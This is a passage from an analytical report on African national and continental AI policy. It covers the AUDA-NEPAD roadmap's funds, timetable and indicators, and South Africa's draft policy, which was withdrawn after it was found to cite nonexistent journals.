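Rwanda launched its national AI policy in 2023, before either continental document existed. The policy named a lead ministry, chose health, agriculture and education as priorities, and planned an office for responsible AI. Rwanda also planned sandboxes, so most of the roadmap's early steps offered its government little new guidance. The policy was weaker on money and monitoring. The government estimated that it needed $76.5 million over five years but had no separate budget line for AI, and the policy mentioned a monitoring framework without giving details.

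Zimbabwe, which was drafting its policy later than Rwanda, had a second draft by mid-2025 and promised to launch the final version by October, but had not published it when Shehu and Onunwa finished their review. Its priorities were health, education, agriculture and government services, almost the same as Rwanda's. It had no AI budget for 2025 and little sign of a monitoring framework, so drafting after the continental documents had not yet solved the problems that Rwanda had.

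Shehu and Onunwa describe Zimbabwe as aligned with the Continental AI Strategy, and make similar comments about Namibia's preparations and Nigeria's draft. They connect Ghana's strategy with the 2021 Smart Africa blueprint. None of their 24 country profiles mentions AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap. This suggests that the Continental AI Strategy is the better-known reference for governments, but the evidence is only indirect, since a strategy could cite the roadmap without the reviewers noting it.

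Resemblance to the roadmap is weak evidence that it influenced a national strategy. Côte d'Ivoire first unveiled its strategy in September 2024 and launched it in March 2025, a month after the roadmap came out. The strategy appears to match the roadmap closely, with a "Safe AI" label for certified systems, a national AI agency, a fund for start-ups and a monitoring plan. Given the earlier unveiling, these similarities probably do not come from the final roadmap.

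National strategies may also have influenced the continental documents. Egypt, which had a national strategy by 2021, chaired the AU's working group on AI, and the AU summarised existing national strategies in an annex to its own strategy. The continental documents partly repeat what countries like Egypt and Rwanda had already decided.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa, where AUDA-NEPAD is based, scored 19 in the October 2025 review for its draft policy framework, university AI hubs and public spending on digital research. Six months later, its attempt to turn the framework into a national policy failed.

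The cabinet approved the draft policy for public comment in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. On 24 April, News24 reported that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. According to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), the references were AI "hallucinations", plausible-looking text that a model generates with no basis in fact.

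Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, confirmed the problem and announced the withdrawal on 26 April. He said it was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government news agency. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June so that officials could rework the policy, SAnews reported in *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The official notice followed on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

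Malatsi gave a fuller account in September. He said he had given his department robust feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But he also said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*).

The new draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and the public can comment only after that. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the drafting team was working towards that date. A week before the deadline, officials told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. Members were meanwhile considering a dedicated AI law, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

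South Africa will therefore miss the AU's first-phase deadline for national strategies, which is the end of 2026. It could still meet the roadmap's 2027 date for regulation, but would have only nine months after March for public comment, revisions and any new law.

More continental guidance would probably not have prevented the failure, because nobody had checked the references. The roadmap doesn't include an outside review of national drafts before publication. The Continental AI Strategy comes closer, with plans for governments to learn from each other and for the AU to give technical help. An expert from another country could have caught the problem by looking up a few of the references.

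The case also shows that the October 2025 scores don't measure whether the evidence behind a policy is sound. Shehu and Onunwa gave credit for consultation, funding and active institutions, and South Africa had all three.

### Whether governments look to their regional blocs first

The press freedom group MISA argues that continental plans need a stronger regional link. Its regional director, Tabani Moyo, argued this at a meeting of the AU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Cairo in November 2024. MISA's *Bottom-up approach imperative for AI development in Africa* (2024) reports his view that member states see their RECs as "their immediate reality" and find a continental plan more abstract.

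Moyo wanted matching documents at the continental, regional and national levels: a strategy setting out aims and priorities, a framework for carrying it out, and a policy framework. Without them, he expected governments to keep rushing ahead separately and leave gaps in their rules. He was talking about the Continental AI Strategy, since the final roadmap did not yet exist.

The roadmap, published three months later, includes part of what Moyo wanted. AUDA-NEPAD gives the RECs a share in setting common standards, checking national strategies and running regional research centres. They would also help to align funding and collect data on progress. But AUDA-NEPAD does not ask each REC to write its own AI strategy or implementation plan, which was the main thing he wanted.

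The timing is a bigger problem, because AUDA-NEPAD schedules regional governance frameworks for 2028-2030, after governments have written their national rules. If a regional economic community then agrees on a common standard, some of its members may have to change laws they have only just passed. Drafting the regional framework first would avoid this, but it could delay countries that are ready to act.

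Many countries belong to more than one REC, which also complicates Moyo's proposal. Tanzania, for example, is in both the East African Community and the Southern African Development Community (SADC). If the two blocs adopted different AI standards, Tanzania would need to know which to follow, and the roadmap has no rule for this.

MISA based its argument on a year of research in southern Africa, so it may apply less well elsewhere. Regional bodies were also more involved in the Continental AI Strategy than Moyo's account suggests, since the AU credits staff from five RECs, including SADC and the West African bloc ECOWAS, with contributions. But helping to write a continental document does not give a region a plan that its ministries can use. A regional plan would be most useful to countries such as Botswana, which have few AI specialists in government and would otherwise have to adapt the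 continental documents on their own.

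## What has been carried out since the roadmap was published?

The first phase of AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap runs to the end of 2027, so it has a year left as of December 2026. The most visible progress is in funding. In February 2026 the AU launched the larger fund in which AUDA-NEPAD wants to place an AI investment fund, but there is no known announcement of the AI fund itself. A United Nations body is also building a readiness index much like the one in the roadmap, but AUDA-NEPAD is not among its listed supporters.

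### The timetable

AUDA-NEPAD plans to lay the foundations in 2025-2027 with national rules, university training, pilots, and the first investment funds and grants. In 2028-2030, AI would spread more widely through public administration, health systems and customs, and research centres would grow.

Eight of the proposals depend on continental bodies or on projects in several countries. Only three of them appear in the timetable. AUDA-NEPAD promises the other five elsewhere in the document without giving dates.

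| Deliverable | What AUDA-NEPAD proposed | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | $200 million over five years | 2025-2027 | No known launch; the fund meant to house it exists |
| Grant fund | $100 million over five years | 2025-2027 for the first grants | Unclear |
| Sector pilots | Projects in farming, education and health care | 2025-2027 | Some national projects; continental programme unclear |
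| AI challenge | Yearly contest with prizes of $100,000 to $2 million | None | Unclear |
| Readiness index | Scores for infrastructure, governance, research and workforce | None | No known AUDA-NEPAD index; a UN index is in preparation |
| Dashboard | Online tracking of AI policy, use and investment | None | Unclear |
| Annual report | Yearly review of AI across the continent | None | Unclear |
| Governance Advisory Council | Expert advice on policy, ethics and safety | None | Unclear |

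AUDA-NEPAD may have begun work on the items marked unclear, since an agency can spend years preparing a fund or a council before announcing it.

The AU has described its progress in general terms. In April 2025, two months after the roadmap was published, AU Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf said that AUDA-NEPAD and other AU institutions were actively helping member states (Future Media News, 2025). The AU presented this help as part of its own five-year implementation plan, so it is hard to tell how much of the help came from the roadmap.

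### The two funds

The grant fund would give 70% of its money to start-ups and 30% to research. The investment fund would buy shares in growing AI companies or lend to them. But in an earlier chapter of the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD describes the investment fund as a source of grants and seed money for research and innovation hubs. Potential contributors would need to know which description is right, because the fund could not recover money it gave as grants.

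AUDA-NEPAD wants to set up the AI investment fund inside the African Education, Science, Technology and Innovation Fund, a joint project of the AU and the African Development Bank. The AU officially launched this larger fund at its February 2026 summit, according to Capital Ethiopia's *The Continental Strategy Shifts focus to green and digital economy by 2034* (2026). The launch removes one obstacle to setting up the AI fund.

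The larger fund may not have much room for the AI fund. Blessing (2025) reported in *African Development Bank, AU Partner to Launch $300 Million Innovation Fund* that the AU and the bank were planning a total of $300 million for the larger fund in April 2025. A $200 million AI fund would take two-thirds of that, leaving $100 million for education and the other listed technologies, including robotics and cloud computing.

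The final size was still unconfirmed after the launch, according to *The 39th AU Summit* (2026), a South Korean government article on smartcity.go.kr based on information from the country's trade agency. The investments it lists are in teacher training, education technology and laboratories for practical skills. These would support the roadmap's aims for schools and colleges but would not give AI start-ups capital.

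In July 2026, AUDA-NEPAD and the firm that manages the fund launched a fund for renewable energy, power transmission and cleaner industry. They hoped to reach a first closing, when the first group of investors commits money, at a business forum later in the year, according to African Business' *AUDA-NEPAD launches Africa Green Transition PPP Fund* (2026). The roadmap names neither a manager nor a target closing date for the AI fund.

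The two AI funds would also be large for the agency, together matching the value of its current programme portfolio. That portfolio was worth just over $300 million in September 2026, up from about $30 million four years earlier, according to *From vision to delivery* (2026), a partner-content article in New African. The agency's chief executive, Nardos Bekele-Thomas, wants it to reach $1 billion by 2029. That would be enough to include both funds, but AI projects would compete with roads, energy, food and health for the new money.

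AI does not appear to be among AUDA-NEPAD's top priorities. The priorities that AU leaders endorsed in February 2026 covered human capital, agriculture, climate, health, industry and infrastructure, according to African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities* (2026). AI could come under any of these, so its absence from the list is only weak evidence that leaders have passed it over.

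Time is now a constraint as well. A five-year fund that opened in 2027 would run until 2032, two years after the roadmap ends.

### What the money could pay for

The two funds total $300 million over five years, or $60 million a year. Divided equally among the AU's 55 members, that is about $1.1 million each per year. Research would get $6 million a year from the grant fund, or about $109,000 per country, which might pay for a small team but not a computing centre.

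For some governments, $1.1 million would still be a large addition. It is more than three times what Zambia had set aside for AI regulation, training and public awareness, but only a seventh of what Ethiopia gave its AI institute in one year. Kenya's figure for its own national plan is $1.1 billion up to 2030, or roughly $200 million a year, which is more than three times the two funds' spending for the whole continent. This comparison is inexact because most of Kenya's money is for infrastructure, while AUDA-NEPAD's funds are mainly for companies and researchers.

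An equal division is also unlikely, because investors fund companies that are ready to grow, and those are concentrated in a few places. Lerato Mataboge, an AU commissioner, said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of the funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality*. If the $200 million investment fund followed the same pattern, those four countries would get $166 million. The other 51 would share $34 million, or about $133,000 each per year.

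AUDA-NEPAD could prevent this by reserving part of the fund for countries with few start-ups, or by using the grant fund to prepare companies there for later investment. The roadmap has measures for women and young people but no rule for dividing money between countries. But with a reserve, the fund might have to back weaker companies and could find it harder to attract private investors.

The roadmap also compares the funds with government spending elsewhere. France's five-year, €1.5 billion programme spends about five times as much per year on a single country, but the two funds together would be larger than the $125 million Canadian strategy that AUDA-NEPAD credits with increasing research and talent. The comparison is less useful for learning from other countries' mistakes, because AUDA-NEPAD lists the same three problems for the Canadian, French and European Union programmes: a lack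 of diversity, limited data privacy and misuse of AI.

### The challenge, the council and the pilots

AUDA-NEPAD based its AI challenge on the work of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each year, start-ups and universities would compete to solve a problem in a field such as health or farming. The DARPA successes that AUDA-NEPAD cites, which are the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft, came from years of funded research rather than prize contests. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles, which the roadmap also mentions, are a closer model. Entrants in such contests usually pay for their own work before anyone wins, which favours teams that already have money. The roadmap gives a range for the prizes but not the number of winners or a total budget.

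The AU has its own contest, a presidential AI and robotics competition for young people, which Capital Ethiopia lists among the programmes under the union's education and science strategies. It could help to find future entrants for the AI challenge, but it would not replace a contest that pays companies up to $2 million.

The Governance Advisory Council would bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. AUDA-NEPAD does not specify how many members it would have, who would appoint them, or whether governments would have to respond to its advice. Smart Africa, the alliance behind the 2021 blueprint, has since announced an Africa AI Council. If both councils advise the same governments on AI policy, AUDA-NEPAD will have to show what its own adds.

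AUDA-NEPAD does not specify how many pilots there should be, which countries would host them or who would pay, so it is hard to say when the milestone for pilots would be met. A health ministry that tested a diagnostic program on its own initiative would arguably count. Several governments had AI projects under way by October 2025, some of which began before the roadmap.

Other parts of the AU may also run the pilots. At the February 2026 summit, leaders made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI and digital health. Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, will give him technical and operational support, so it is well placed to coordinate hospital trials. The tutoring pilots would fit into AUDA-NEPAD's own plan for technology in schools, EdTech 2030.

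Start-ups are also getting support outside the roadmap. Whitehead (2026), in *Ethiopia Hosts Pan-African AI Residency for 51 Innovators*, reported in November that Ethiopia had brought together participants from 12 countries in Addis Ababa. The residency resembles the incubators that AUDA-NEPAD wants by 2027, but this alone does not show that it resulted from the roadmap.

### How AUDA-NEPAD would measure progress

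The roadmap's indicators include the number of countries with AI strategies, the share of national income spent on AI research, AI's contribution to the economy, and the number of jobs it creates. AUDA-NEPAD gives no starting values for these indicators and no targets for 2027 or 2030, so almost any increase could be counted as success.

AUDA-NEPAD could easily have fixed this. For the first indicator, it could have used the AU's July 2024 count of six countries as the baseline and set a target of, say, 30 by the end of 2027. Readers could then have judged whether the continent was on course, although a count would not measure the quality of the strategies.

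AI's contribution to the economy is much harder to measure. Suppose a bank uses AI to detect fraud and its profits rise. An economist would have to decide whether to count the whole increase, only the losses the software prevented, or just what the bank paid for the software. Two countries that chose differently could report very different results from the same use of AI. AUDA-NEPAD plans standardised indicators but has not set out a method for measuring AI's economic contribution.

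AUDA-NEPAD would both lead the work and measure it, developing and managing the dashboard with help from the AU Commission, the regional blocs and national bodies. This is practical because the agency already works with all 55 governments, but it would also have an interest in favourable results. An outside review of the data would reduce that problem.

The promise of "real-time" data on the dashboard looks too ambitious. Some information, such as new laws or announced investments, is easy to update as it appears, but figures on jobs and research spending depend on surveys and national accounts, which statistics offices often publish months or years later.

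The roadmap is unclear about which of two secretariats should receive national reports, and this also affects how soon reporting can start. Agenda 2063's second ten-year plan already has a working review system, and its first biennial review gave the continent an overall score of 53%, according to New African. Adding a few AI questions to that review would probably be quicker than creating a new secretariat, although AI might get little attention in a review of the whole development plan.

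The UN Economic Commission for Africa may be the first to publish the readiness index. It planned to test its method in the last quarter of 2026 and publish an African index, with country profiles, between January and June 2027, according to *African AI Readiness and Maturity Data Stories*, an entry on the website of PARIS21, a partnership for development statistics. The entry lists the AU Commission, the AU's statistics institute and the African Development Bank as supporters.

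This index covers much of what AUDA-NEPAD wanted to measure, including infrastructure, governance and skills. The commission also plans to assess how prepared national statistics offices are for AI, and wants governments to use the results to learn from each other as well as to compare ranks. If the commission publishes on time, AUDA-NEPAD would have little reason to build a second index. It could use the UN's figures as the baseline its indicators lack, though more than two of the roadmap's six years would have passed by then.

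A private project also covers some of the dashboard's functions. In February 2026 a Ghanaian foundation launched open-access tools for tracking AI strategies, rules and computing infrastructure across Africa, according to Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa’s digital future* (2026). AUDA-NEPAD could use such a service for public information, but governments would still need to supply unpublished figures on spending and results.

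### Other plans for African AI

In April 2025, participants in a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, issued the Africa Declaration on AI. It proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. This is the largest sum proposed, 200 times the combined size of AUDA-NEPAD's two funds. But the plan has no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising the money, according to News Ghana, so for now it competes with the roadmap mainly for attention rather than funding.

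The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme followed in February 2026 with the AI 10 Billion Initiative. They aim to raise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Spread over ten years, $10 billion would be about $1 billion a year, roughly 17 times what AUDA-NEPAD's funds would spend. The jobs target is harder to believe because it works out at $250 per job. Nearly all the jobs would have to come from AI's wider effects on the economy rather than from projects the initiative pays for.

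The bank has its own AI roadmap, with phases in 2025-2027, 2028-2031 and 2032-2035. The first phase covers the same years as AUDA-NEPAD's, which should make joint projects easier to schedule. Ousmane Fall, one of the bank's directors, said Africa's challenge was no longer what to do but "doing it on time", according to Daily News' *Africa's trillion-dollar AI opportunity* (2026).

AUDA-NEPAD gave itself the lead role in carrying out AI policy, but the bank may have more influence. It is a partner in the fund that would house the AI investment fund, a founder of the $10 billion initiative and a supporter of the UN index. If it financed AI through its own initiative, AUDA-NEPAD's investment fund would lose its most obvious backer. The bank could equally use the AI fund as one channel for the money it raises, which would give the roadmap a realistic source of finance.

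Regional plans pose a smaller risk of duplication. The East African Community has committed its members to set up a regional AI fund that would combine public and private money, iAfrica reported. AUDA-NEPAD wants AI funding to fit the regional blocs' innovation strategies and development priorities. An East African fund could serve that aim, for example by investing in companies too small for a continental fund, but start-ups would benefit less if both funds pursued the same few companies in Nairobi.

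The AU has also kept AI on its political agenda, with a policy dialogue in May 2025 and a G20-AU summit that September. In April 2026 its Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI governance, peace and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap largely omits peace and security.
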